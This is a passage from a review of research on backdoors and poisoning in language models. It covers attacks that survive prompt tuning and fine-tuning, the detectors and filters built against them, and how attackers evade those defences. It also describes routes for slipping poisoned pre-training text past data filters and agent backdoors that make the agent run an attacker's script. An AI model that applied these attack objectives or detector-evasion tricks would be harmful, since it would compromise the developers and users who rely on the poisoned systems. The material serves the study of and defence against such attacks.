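A backdoor stays in the weights when the user trains only a soft prompt, but it might still stop working. The soft prompt changes what the model computes for every input, including those with the trigger, and a large enough change could stop the trigger from producing the attacker's label. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, yet Kurita and colleagues found that their backdoors often survived it. Researchers have to test both methods on the same poisoned model to find out which one leaves users more vulnerable.

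### One poisoned model, five ways to tune it

In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and Meta's text generator LLaMA-7B. They trained all the weights of each model on data that included 800 to 1,500 examples with a trigger. The trigger was a rare token, a fixed sentence about watching a film, or a grammatical pattern that the attacker applies by rewriting the whole input. Each backdoor worked more than 95% of the time before the user's training began.

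In the more realistic version of the experiment, the attacker knows the task but not the user's dataset, and has to poison the model with a similar dataset. When the user's dataset was SST-2, which contains sentences from film reviews, Zhao and colleagues used IMDB reviews.

They then acted as the user and tuned each poisoned model on clean SST-2 data with full fine-tuning, LoRA, prompt tuning, P-tuning v1 and P-tuning v2. P-tuning v1 uses a small extra network to produce a soft prompt, and P-tuning v2 adds extra vectors at every attention layer. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the percentage of triggered test sentences that got the attacker's label. They did not run P-tuning v2 on LLaMA.

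| Model and trigger | Full fine-tuning | P-tuning v2 | LoRA | P-tuning v1 | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rare word | 77.6 | 98.3 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.8 |
| BERT, sentence | 68.2 | 95.9 | 100 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
| BERT, grammar | 67.9 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| RoBERTa, rare word | 13.8 | 43.8 | 99.7 | 100 | 100 |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.4 | 66.3 | 87.1 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| RoBERTa, grammar | 58.5 | 66.4 | 71.1 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
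| LLaMA, rare word | 33.7 | – | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14.2 | – | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaMA, grammar | 47.2 | – | 70.9 | 87.0 | 95.1 |

Full fine-tuning gave the lowest attack success rate in every case, at least 21 points below prompt tuning. With LLaMA and the sentence trigger, the gap was 86 points. Users could not have detected the backdoor from accuracy on clean inputs, since prompt tuning on BERT reached 91.1% with the rare-word backdoor and 91.2% without it.

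Full fine-tuning on a user's clean data weakens a backdoor only by changing the weights it relies on, because nothing in that data targets the backdoor. Prompt tuning doesn't change those weights, since it trains only a few added parameters.

Prompts as such are not the cause, because backdoors also survive other methods that freeze the model's original weights. LoRA uses no prompt and trains only a small set of added weights, yet the backdoors survived it nearly as well as they survived prompt tuning. *Obliviate* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports the same for adapters, which are small trained layers placed between the model's own layers. On RoBERTa-base, two task-agnostic backdoors still changed at least 98% of correct answers on three tasks, with an attack counted as successful if any of six triggers worked.

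Results for P-tuning v2 suggest that the number of trained parameters matters too. On RoBERTa, the attack's success rate averaged 58.8% over the three triggers with P-tuning v2, compared with 27.2% for full fine-tuning and 90.4% for P-tuning v1. Zhao and colleagues conclude that training more parameters makes a model forget more. That can't be the whole explanation, because on BERT, P-tuning v2 was never more than about seven points below P-tuning v1. LoRA also averaged 86.0% on RoBERTa, although it often trains about as many parameters as P-tuning v2. In Kim and colleagues' set-up, LoRA made up 0.47% of the model, within the 0.1% to 3% range for P-tuning v2. The learning rate may also play a part, since it was the only setting that noticeably changed the attack's success in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

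### Backdoors that survived full fine-tuning

When the attacker had the user's own dataset, the sentence trigger in LLaMA succeeded 99.7% of the time under full fine-tuning, up from 14.2% with the substitute data. The grammatical trigger succeeded 92.3% of the time, and only the rare word stayed low, at 36.0%. Zhao and colleagues think that training overwrites less when the data resembles what the attacker used, which makes sense, because the weights then need to change less. But with BERT, the rare word's success rate fell from 77.6% with the substitute data to 45.8% with the user's data.

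All three triggers also still worked on LLaMA at least 90% of the time after full fine-tuning on CR, a set of product reviews, even though the attacker had only substitute data. The 86-point gap on SST-2 is therefore close to a best case for full fine-tuning, and users can't expect a gap that large.

On CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, the rare word and the fixed sentence succeeded at least 98% of the time after full fine-tuning on all three models. These figures are probably weak evidence about backdoors. The attacker's target was label 0, which means "ungrammatical" in the standard dataset, and inserting a stray token into a grammatical sentence makes it ungrammatical, so a clean model might well give the same answer. Zhao and colleagues report no rates for clean models, so readers cannot subtract this effect.

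### How much clean data it takes

Wei and colleagues tested whether more training would eventually remove a backdoor. They used POR (predefined output representation), a task-agnostic attack that Shen and colleagues published in 2021. Like NeuBA, it ties each trigger to a target vector at the start marker. To preserve the model's normal behaviour, a POR attacker keeps the poisoned model close to a clean copy, whereas a NeuBA attacker continues the pre-training task.

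Let f(x; θ) be the poisoned model's output for sentence x, let f₀(x) be the clean copy's output, and let x + t be the sentence with trigger t in it. The attacker minimises

λ₁ · E[d(f(x + t; θ), v)] + λ₂ · E[d(f(x; θ), f₀(x))],

where v is the target vector for t, d is a distance, E is an average over sentences, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. The first term plants the backdoor and the second hides it. The whole job is cheap. On one consumer graphics card, Wei and colleagues could poison RoBERTa-base in under 25 minutes and RoBERTa-large in under 70.

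In one experiment, the POR backdoor was planted in RoBERTa-base, and the model was then tuned on samples of AG News of increasing size. The attack success rate fell gradually as the sample grew under full fine-tuning but stayed high under prompt tuning. At 6,000 examples, the prompt-tuned model's outputs for news stories containing the trigger were still close to the target vector, while the fine-tuned model's were far from it.

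This test covered one model, one attack and one task, and the amount of clean data needed to weaken a backdoor varies a lot. According to Wei and colleagues, Shen's team found that POR's triggers lost most of their effect only when the training set exceeded 32,000 examples. Zhang and colleagues' NeuBA backdoors survived full fine-tuning on more than 67,000 sentences, as long as the triggers did not appear in them. A large clean dataset helps a user who trains all the weights, but it doesn't guarantee a clean model. It seems to help less when the user trains only a soft prompt.

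A planted backdoor can fail even when the model's weights are frozen. Wei and colleagues tested BToP, NeuBA and POR on prompt-tuned models in 72 combinations of attack, model and task. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of six triggers led to a wrong label. The success rate was above 99% in 39 of the combinations, but NeuBA's rate was only 13.1% on a spam filter built on RoBERTa-large and 11.1% on an inference task with BERT-large.

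The attack success rate topped 99% in 20 of 24 combinations for soft prompts at the input alone, compared with 19 of 48 for P-tuning v2. P-tuning v2's extra parameters may explain the gap, but so could the choice of attack, because Wei and colleagues used BToP against the input-only prompts and NeuBA and POR against P-tuning v2. Zhao and colleagues ran the same attacks on both kinds of prompt, so their results are better evidence on whether extra parameters help.

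A variant of POR produces the target vector at every token, so the attack is no longer limited to tasks that label whole sentences. Wei and colleagues used it against named entity recognition, where the model marks each word as part of a person's name, a place and so on. Accuracy on clean text hardly changed. When the trigger was present, the models tended to put every word into the same class, and F1, a combined measure of missed and false detections, fell by 75 to 86 points.

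Freezing the weights can also let one backdoored model affect more tasks. A company that fine-tunes a model for ten tasks ends up with ten copies, and each round of training may damage the backdoor. With prompt tuning, the company runs one copy with a different soft prompt for each task, so the same triggers may work on all ten. Cleaning the model for just one task would require a separate copy, which prompt tuning is meant to avoid.

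### Attacks designed for frozen weights

Kurita and colleagues' attacker had to plan for the victim's training by penalising updates that would damage the backdoor. Hong and Wang (2023), in *PETA*, adapted this idea to users who train only small added modules. Let θ be the model's weights and δ the weights of the module. The attacker solves

minimise L_attack(θ, δ*(θ)) over θ, where δ*(θ) is the δ that minimises L_user(θ, δ).

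L_user measures how badly the model does on clean task data, so δ*(θ) is the module an ordinary user would end up with. L_attack measures how badly the model with that module does on a mix of clean and triggered examples. Solving this exactly would mean retraining the module after every change to θ, so Hong and Wang alternate, updating the model once and then the module once. They then discard the module and publish the model.

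The tests used RoBERTa-base with LoRA and adapters, which trained 0.5% of the parameters. The attacker triggers the backdoor by paraphrasing the input to sound like the Bible. When inputs from other classes were paraphrased this way, the backdoored models gave them the target label 87.2% to 96.6% of the time on offensive posts and over 99.7% of the time on AG News. If the attacker prepared the model for LoRA and the user trained adapters instead, or the reverse, the backdoor still succeeded at least 92.7% of the time.

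For comparison, Hong and Wang also tested a simpler attack that poisons the model in the ordinary way, without simulating the user's training. It succeeded 81.6% to 84.7% of the time on offensive posts and over 99% of the time on AG News. Simulating the training added only 6 to 12 percentage points on offensive posts and almost nothing on AG News, so an attacker hardly needs to plan for the user's training when the weights are frozen.

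In 2023, Gu and colleagues reported what sounds like the opposite result, that models forget backdoors under parameter-efficient tuning. Hong and Wang point out that Gu's attacker poisons only the added module, which the victim then trains further. That training updates every parameter that stores the backdoor. To counter the forgetting, Gu and colleagues strengthened the attack with a method that controls the gradients during poisoning. The two findings are consistent because in both cases the user's training weakens only what is stored in the parameters it updates.

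Small modules can protect a user when the training data is poisoned. A module with little capacity tends to learn the main task before it learns a rare trigger, so stopping training early may leave the trigger unlearned. The safer tuning method therefore depends on whether the threat comes from the model or the data, which is often unknown.

An attacker could adapt a nested objective like PETA's by adding a term that rewards normal behaviour in the published weights, while keeping the term that rewards the backdoor after simulated training. The downloaded model would then pass a test for backdoors, and the user's own training would activate the backdoor. Because the attack would depend on that training, the attacker would probably have to predict it more accurately than PETA does. Training can also bring out bad behaviour without an attacker. In Li and colleagues' tests, training on purely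 harmless examples was enough to compromise the safety training of models tuned to follow instructions.

The same survey reports that weight-editing attacks, which change selected weights directly, worked on earlier models but had less effect on modern open ones. It also reports that a backdoor that was supposed to transfer almost perfectly from one language to another failed completely on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. These attacks differ from the ones above, so the results don't show that POR or PETA would fail on a current model, but they are a reason not to assume that results on BERT and RoBERTa apply to newer models.

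### Searching for target vectors

Frozen weights also help the defender. If the user's training can't change the backdoor, a defender who finds it in the downloaded model knows what it will look like in the finished system. LMSanitator, a defence proposed by Wei and colleagues, relies on this.

Earlier detectors tried to reconstruct the trigger by searching for words that push any input towards one label. This works poorly on task-agnostic backdoors because the downloaded model doesn't have labels yet, and because words are discrete, so gradient descent can't move smoothly from one to the next. PICCOLO, a leading detector of this kind, found none of the real triggers in 12 models that Wei and colleagues had poisoned with POR, even after they added a classifier to supply labels.

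LMSanitator looks for the target vector instead. It uses two observations about backdoored models:

- Adding a trigger to a sentence moves the model's output much further than adding any other word does.
- Two unrelated sentences that contain the same trigger have almost the same output, however far apart they were without it.

The defender needs the suspect model, a copy of it and about 2,000 ordinary sentences. Both models process each sentence, but in one of them the defender inserts seven trainable vectors at a random place among the token embeddings. These vectors work like a soft prompt and don't have to match real words. Gradient descent adjusts them to minimise

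L = L_D + L_div + 0.5 · L_P.

L_D is minus the average squared distance between the two models' outputs, so it falls as the inserted vectors push the output away from normal. L_div is minus an entropy, and it falls as the outputs for different sentences become more alike. The method computes this entropy for each number in the output vector across a batch of 32 sentences. The entropy is greatest when all 32 values are equal, where it reaches ln 32 ≈ 3.466. The default filter accepts only results above 3.446, so the outputs have to be nearly identical. L_P steers the search away from target vectors it has already found.

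Most searches for a backdoor fail because the loss is flat nearly everywhere. When RoBERTa-large contained a single backdoor, about one search in 20 found it. Wei and colleagues therefore restart the search many times from different points, beginning with a large learning rate and cutting it to a hundredth as soon as a clear gradient appears. They discard any result that depends on inserted vectors outside the range of real word embeddings, since no text could produce them.

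With 30 restarts per model, LMSanitator correctly classified 92.8% of 960 models, half of them poisoned. It missed 40 of the 480 poisoned models and wrongly flagged 29 of the 480 clean ones. It did worst on RoBERTa-large, missing 27 of 120 poisoned models. The check took about 6 minutes for most smaller models and 16 minutes for most larger ones.

A false alarm rate of 6% matters more outside the laboratory, because most models there are clean. Suppose one model in 100 on a public site has such a backdoor. Among 10,000 models, the detector would catch about 92 of the 100 poisoned ones and flag about 600 clean ones, so about 87% of its alarms would be false. A developer who can pick another model can tolerate this, but it is a bigger problem for a site that wants to remove bad uploads automatically.

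A developer who wants to keep using the suspect model can run a longer search, with 1,000 restarts, to list its target vectors. This search found 239 of the 252 target vectors in 42 poisoned models of 12 types. It also found 11 of the 12 in two poisoned models that the NeuBA team had uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The longer search takes about 3 to 24 hours, but the developer needs to run it only once for all the tasks that share the model.

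### Checking signs while the system runs

Once the developer has a list of target vectors, a monitor compares each output of the running model with it. The exact numbers shift somewhat after prompt tuning, but Wei and colleagues noticed that the pattern of positive and negative signs stays nearly the same. If the output F and the target vector v each have d numbers, the monitor counts

N = the number of positions where F and v have the same sign,

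and raises an alarm if N is more than 0.8d. In BERT-base, d is 768, so the threshold is 614 matches. If the signs of a clean output were random, it would match at about 384 positions, and Wei and colleagues put the chance of a false alarm at around 10⁻⁶⁶. That number assumes that each sign is independent of the others, which is unlikely in a trained network. Their measurements are more convincing. In the four cases that they examined closely, the monitor flagged no clean inputs.

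After prompt tuning, this check can use the model's normal output, so it needs no second run, and it added between about 7% and 20% to the running time. It would not work after full fine-tuning if the training had moved the output away from the target vector. When the check finds a match, the system deletes one word at a time, then two at a time and so on, until the match disappears. It then classifies the remaining text, so the user still gets an answer, which is usually correct.

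With the monitor in place, the attack success rate dropped below 5% in 50 of the 72 combinations and below 1% in 40. It stayed above 15% in five, and the highest rate was 37.1%, for NeuBA on restaurant reviews. Wei and colleagues suspect that NeuBA also maps some clean sentences to target vectors, which would interfere with the step that deletes words. On one of the entity-recognition tasks, a trigger still cut BERT-large's F1 score by 61.5 points despite the monitor.

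These results are a best case, because Wei and colleagues gave the monitor any target vectors that the search had missed. They argue that a real attacker wouldn't know which vectors the defender had found. But an attacker who can query the system could try all six triggers, and the monitor can't match a vector that isn't on its list.

An attacker who knows about LMSanitator can also design an attack to evade it. Wei and colleagues modified POR so that triggered sentences no longer produced nearly identical outputs, which undermines the second observation. At one setting, the attack still succeeded 78% of the time on AG News, and LMSanitator detected only half of the poisoned models. A slightly stronger setting reduced the detection rate to 3%, but also reduced the attack's success rate to 41%. Evading detection also lowered accuracy on clean inputs from 92% to 88% and gave the attacker less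 control, since a given trigger led to its usual label only 38% of the time at the first setting and 18% at the second. These drawbacks might be acceptable to an attacker who only wants to make a classifier unreliable, but probably not to one who needs spam to pass as legitimate.

LMSanitator also assumes the backdoor has a target vector. An attack on a known task links the trigger to a label, and different sentences containing the trigger need not produce nearly identical outputs, so the search could easily find nothing.

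### Flagging answers that stay confident

Zhao and colleagues built the Poisoned Sample Identification Module (PSIM) to defend against these attacks on known tasks. Poisoned models tend to assign extremely high confidence to the attacker's label when an input contains the trigger. PSIM makes these inputs stand out by sharply reducing the model's confidence on all others.

The defender takes the suspect model, assigns random labels to the clean training sentences, and trains a soft prompt on them with P-tuning v1. Suppose the task has two labels and the model gives probability p to the first. With random labels, the average loss on a sentence is

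−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = ½. The best the model can do is to answer "50%" for everything. The training data contains no triggers, though, so the model's response to a trigger stays much as it was. An input that still gets a confident answer is probably an attack. Zhao and colleagues reject inputs with a confidence above 0.7 and send all others to the real classifier, which they train separately.

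On RoBERTa and LLaMA, this defense stopped the rare-word attack on SST-2 completely when the attacker had only substitute data, and it cut the sentence attack's success rate to 0.2% or less. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by less than two points. The defense worked less well on BERT, where between 9% and 18% of the sentence attacks succeeded and the filter rejected enough clean inputs to lower accuracy by about six points.

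The filter is weak against grammatical triggers. They still succeeded 20% to 50% of the time on LLaMA with the filter in place, and 51% to 56% when the attacker had poisoned the model with the user's own data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the attacker's grammatical pattern may also occur in ordinary training text. If so, training on random labels would lower the model's confidence about the pattern.

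PSIM also works without frozen weights. When Zhao and colleagues trained the filter on BERT with full fine-tuning, it let through at most 3.6% of rare-word attacks, compared with 7.9% for P-tuning v1. Random labels have no consistent pattern to learn, which may be why even full fine-tuning leaves the link between trigger and label intact. Zhao and colleagues chose P-tuning v1 because it uses less memory and preserved slightly more accuracy.

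The method works much less well on task-agnostic backdoors. Kim and colleagues tested it on RoBERTa-base with adapters, LoRA and prefix-tuning, which trains vectors at every layer. Against POR, it cut the attack's success rate to below 1% in four of nine cases, but in the other five the rate stayed between 56% and 100%. Against NeuBA, the rate never fell below 56%. A target vector isn't tied to any label until the user trains the model, and training on random labels doesn't lead the model to assign the vector a particular label with confidence.

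PSIM also needs a separate filter for each task and has to run every input through the model twice, which offsets some of the efficiency gained from prompt tuning. Zhao and colleagues chose the 0.7 threshold by trying five values on a two-label task, and they acknowledge that they have no systematic way to set it. With four topics, a clean input should get a confidence of about 25%, so the threshold would need adjusting.

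### Training the added layers to ignore triggers

Kim and colleagues' own defence, Obliviate, works during the user's training and needs no separate filter. It adds two terms to the usual task loss:

L = L_task − λ₁ · Σ‖W‖ + λ₂ · Σ‖a‖.

W stands for the weights of each added layer. Because of the minus sign, larger weights lower the loss, which gives the clean added layers more influence on the output relative to the frozen layers that contain the backdoor. The attention scores, a, measure how much each input token contributes to the vector that the classifier uses. Triggers get unusually high scores, and the last term penalizes concentrating attention on any one token. ‖a‖ is about 0.32 if ten tokens share the attention equally and 1 if one token gets all of it. The user trains only on clean text and doesn't need to know the trigger.

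On RoBERTa-base, Obliviate lowered the attack success rate by an average of 83.6 points across three task-agnostic attacks and lowered clean accuracy by 0.78 points. POR's success rate on SST-2 fell from 100% to between 4.6% and 9.0%. Kim and colleagues also attacked their own defence with a version of POR that enlarges the poisoned weights and keeps the trigger's attention scores from standing out. This attack succeeded 4.8% to 10.6% of the time.

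The comparison method, RECIPE, cleans the downloaded model before anyone tunes it. It left POR's success rate between 12.7% and 32.4% and lowered accuracy by roughly two to four points. Later training could repair that damage under full fine-tuning, but not when the weights are frozen.

Obliviate is less effective against triggers that aren't inserted words. When the model had a backdoor for a known task and the trigger was a grammatical pattern, the attack still worked 31% to 43% of the time, because there is no single conspicuous token for the attention term to suppress. The term that rewards large weights also has no minimum, so training never converges and the user has to stop it after a fixed number of rounds. Kim and colleagues tested adapters, LoRA and prefix-tuning, but not soft prompts added only at the input, which have far fewer trained parameters to enlarge.

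## Poisoned documents in the pre-training data

Attacks like BToP and POR work only if somebody downloads the attacker's model. A weaker attacker can only put text on the web and hope that a developer collects it. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call this data poisoning because the victim runs the training, whereas in model poisoning the attacker does. A data poisoner can't choose target vectors or add a loss term that protects the backdoor, and doesn't know when the text will be used in training.

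Prompting does not change a model's weights, so users who only prompt a model rely on its developer to filter poisoned documents out of the pre-training data or remove their effects with further training before release.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to measure poisoned documents as a percentage of the training data. That made large models look safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would need more poisoned documents to reach the same percentage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tests whether the number of poisoned documents matters instead. It was a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

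The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using a computing budget efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the clean text. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write nonsense after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

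Souly and colleagues chose a backdoor that makes models produce nonsense because its effect can be measured right after pre-training. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can't be measured at that stage, since a model without safety training will continue a harmful text anyway. They had each model continue 300 unseen passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

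The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training data, that is

- 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model
- 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

If the larger model had needed the same share of poisoned documents as the smaller one, the attacker would have had to place about 5,400. At the 0.1% share that earlier work had assumed, the attacker would have needed about 155,000. With a fixed count, the attacker's work stays the same as developers collect more and more web text, which gives the attacker more places to hide poison.

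Larger models also learn more from each example, which could have cancelled out the effect of the extra clean text. To check, Souly and colleagues trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. This also made little difference, so adding clean text doesn't seem to weaken the poison's effect much, even when the model stays the same size.

The success of a second backdoor, which made the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model switch from English to German, also depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The researchers resumed training from a half-trained public copy and varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data.

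General damage to a model does depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text when part of their training data was corrupted. The relative rise in perplexity was roughly

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Both drifted with model size and training time, but more poison always meant more damage. A few hundred documents in a huge corpus should therefore do almost no general harm, and the usual quality tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

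### Getting the documents into the corpus

Attackers can poison pre-training data by editing Wikipedia. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia by making edits just before the site's regular public snapshots. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data for OLMo, an open model, so these edits alone could poison nearly 0.3% of that data. Wikipedia's share is smaller in newer collections. It accounts for only 0.067% of documents in Dolma 3, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). An attacker who needs to poison 0.1% of that corpus could not do so through Wikipedia alone, but one who needs only 250 documents still could.

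Graf and colleagues studied comment sections instead. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, replaced real comments with poisoned ones on their own copies, and ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3. Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed every filter. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

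0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus. Most of those pages have no comments, so an attacker who skipped them would need to post only about 6,300 times. This assumes that every comment section accepts the post, but in a larger count by the same team, fewer than a quarter of pages with comments had a form that anyone could use without an account.

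It's also doubtful that 250 comments would be enough. The comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain roughly 3% as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Neither study tested a backdoor with so little poisoned text.

The filters let these comments through because they evaluate whole pages, so a good article can pass even with one bad comment. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training or filtering them separately, which would block this route but not others.

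Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues did this to poisoned pages, nonsense text survived in 1.2% of them and the trigger for a jailbreaking attack in 6.7%, but claims that one company's products are better than another's survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would probably stop the attack that Souly and colleagues tested, but it is much less effective against fluent false claims, which look like ordinary opinions.

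Searching the training data for a suspicious trigger or response can also fail. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used gradients to craft training text that taught a model a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the data. The crafted text made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The researchers designed the technique to let dataset owners prove that someone had trained a model on their data, but an attacker could try it too.

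### What survives the developer's later training

After pre-training, developers turn the raw model into an assistant through post-training. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, then train on preferences. One method for preference training is direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the better answer in each pair more likely.

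Post-training can erase a backdoor, much as the victim's own fine-tuning could in Kurita and colleagues' experiments. But the developer post-trains the model only once for everyone, so a backdoor that survives reaches every application that prompts the model.

Someone who only writes a prompt avoids one risk of fine-tuning, which is accidentally training the model on poisoned data. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples were meant to make the models mention something of the attacker's choice, such as a particular country, whenever they did one kind of writing task. Eleven of the models, each in its most vulnerable setting, did so more than 70% of the time.

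Zhang and colleagues tested whether the effects of four poisoning attacks on pre-training data survive post-training. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The poisoned documents looked like chats between a user and an assistant. The attacker can't know how the developer will format conversations, so the researchers used the chat formats of five other models.

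| Attack | What the attacker wants | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Nonsense whenever the trigger appears | Survived, with nonsense in up to 100% of answers |
| Context extraction | The model repeats its prompt when the trigger appears | Survived, and above 1 billion parameters leaked more than a hand-written attack on a clean model |
| Jailbreaking | The model complies with harmful requests when the trigger appears | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
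| Belief manipulation | The model favours a chosen product or a false fact, with no trigger | Survived as a consistent bias |

Context extraction threatens prompted models but not fine-tuned classifiers, which have no system prompt. An application's system prompt can contain private instructions or data, and anyone who knows the trigger could extract them by typing it into the chat.

Jailbreaking may have failed because safety training works against it. The safety data contains many harmful requests with safe answers, but no examples of sensible responses to the trigger for nonsense. Zhang and colleagues mention another possibility, that their models were too weak to learn such a complex behaviour. The jailbreaking trigger often made the models incoherent, so the poison still had some effect, but not one the attacker could use. Backdoors did survive safety training in the earlier *Sleeper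 Agents* experiments, but those researchers had planted them by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data.

An experiment by Souly and colleagues supports the first explanation. They took Pythia models with the German backdoor and trained them on 2,000 German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. The backdoor's success rate dropped to nearly zero. The result is encouraging for behaviours that developers already train against, such as helping with crimes, but less so for others, because a developer would have to guess what the attacker had planted.

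Zhang and colleagues also tested the denial-of-service attack with less poisoned data. The attack clearly survived post-training at 0.001% of the pre-training data (1 million tokens), but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 420,000 poisoned tokens were enough, but about 168,000 were not. The two studies used different documents, and only one included post-training, but their thresholds are compatible when measured by the number of poisoned tokens.

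Evidence is mixed on whether beliefs planted during pre-training persist after post-training. Graf and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data with claims favouring one company over a rival, using three pairs of companies. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, this raised the share of comparisons favouring the attacker's choice by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points of that increase remained after supervised fine-tuning. In the smallest, with 65 million parameters, the increase fell from 18.6 points to 7.4. Larger models therefore recovered better, but Zhang and colleagues found lasting bias in models with up to 7 billion parameters. They tested 100 comparisons and used different post-training data, and either difference could have affected the results.

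Even small effects are worrying in medicine. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a training set with medical misinformation. Harmful answers increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same.

### From nonsense to harmful actions

Anthropic itself limits the 250-document finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour, such as writing nonsense, which a user notices at once. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues that the result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems have.

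Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, partly answered this objection with a much more dangerous backdoor. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker can change the script at any time, and so effectively controls the user's machine.

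They compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. An employee of that company could set it off with a routine request, so the attacker wouldn't need to send the agent anything.

With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the file-path trigger succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the largest model, 51.9% with the middle-sized one and 13.1% with the smallest. The rare string succeeded on 10.5%, 4.0% and 2.1%, respectively. The models almost never ran the malicious command without a trigger, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tasks.

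In these rates, a prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. A rate of 92.7% could mean as little as an 8% chance per attempt, since 1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93. Even an 8% chance would be a serious problem for an agent that encounters the trigger many times a day.

Clean post-training didn't remove the backdoor. The attack rarely worked straight after pre-training, because the model hadn't yet learned to act as an agent. Once supervised fine-tuning had taught it to, the file-path trigger's success rate was 92.0%, and it stayed similar after DPO (91.3%) and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks (92.7%). A developer who tested the model only before fine-tuning could easily miss the backdoor.

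The attack's success depended heavily on how the poison was worded. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant ran the command, much like Zhang and colleagues' chats. Others were ordinary technical texts, such as manuals and notes on software changes, that stated as fact that the command belongs with the trigger. With the file-path trigger and the largest model, the imitated conversations succeeded on 3.2% of prompts and the plain statements on 92.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training overwrites a learned habit of responding but doesn't correct a false belief. This explanation is speculative, but it would also account for the backdoor working in a conversation format absent from the poison. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) also reports that how attackers train a backdoor can affect whether it survives later training.

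Such an attack requires far more poisoned documents than making a model output nonsense does. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the corpus contained about 500,000 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced the number to 2,500, the rare-string trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. They didn't test the more effective file-path trigger with so few documents, so the number a practical attack would need is still unknown. That number might well fall as models grow, since success rose with model size in every setting they tried. But their largest model had only 4 billion parameters, and Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend in their belief experiments, so the pattern may not hold for larger models.

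### Defences that don't need clean data

Hu and colleagues doubt that filtering can solve the problem, because a filter would have to catch nearly all of the poison, and the most effective poison reads like normal documentation. They recommend checking what the agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent must eventually issue a command, and the system around it can run commands in isolation, restrict the agent's permissions or ask a person to confirm risky steps. Someone who only prompts the model can add these safeguards too, since they require no access to the weights or training data.

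False beliefs are harder to stop this way, because the harmful answers look ordinary. Alber and colleagues checked medical answers against a database of established medical relationships. This caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, but about one in five of the answers it flagged was harmless. The check also needs a reliable database for the subject, which wouldn't exist for a question like which of two printers is better.

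Developers could also measure their own exposure, as Zhang and colleagues propose, by planting harmless backdoors in large training runs, using several different amounts of poisoned data, and checking which ones remain at the end. This would provide evidence at the scale of commercial models, which outside researchers can't afford to train.

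## Backdoors stored in soft prompts

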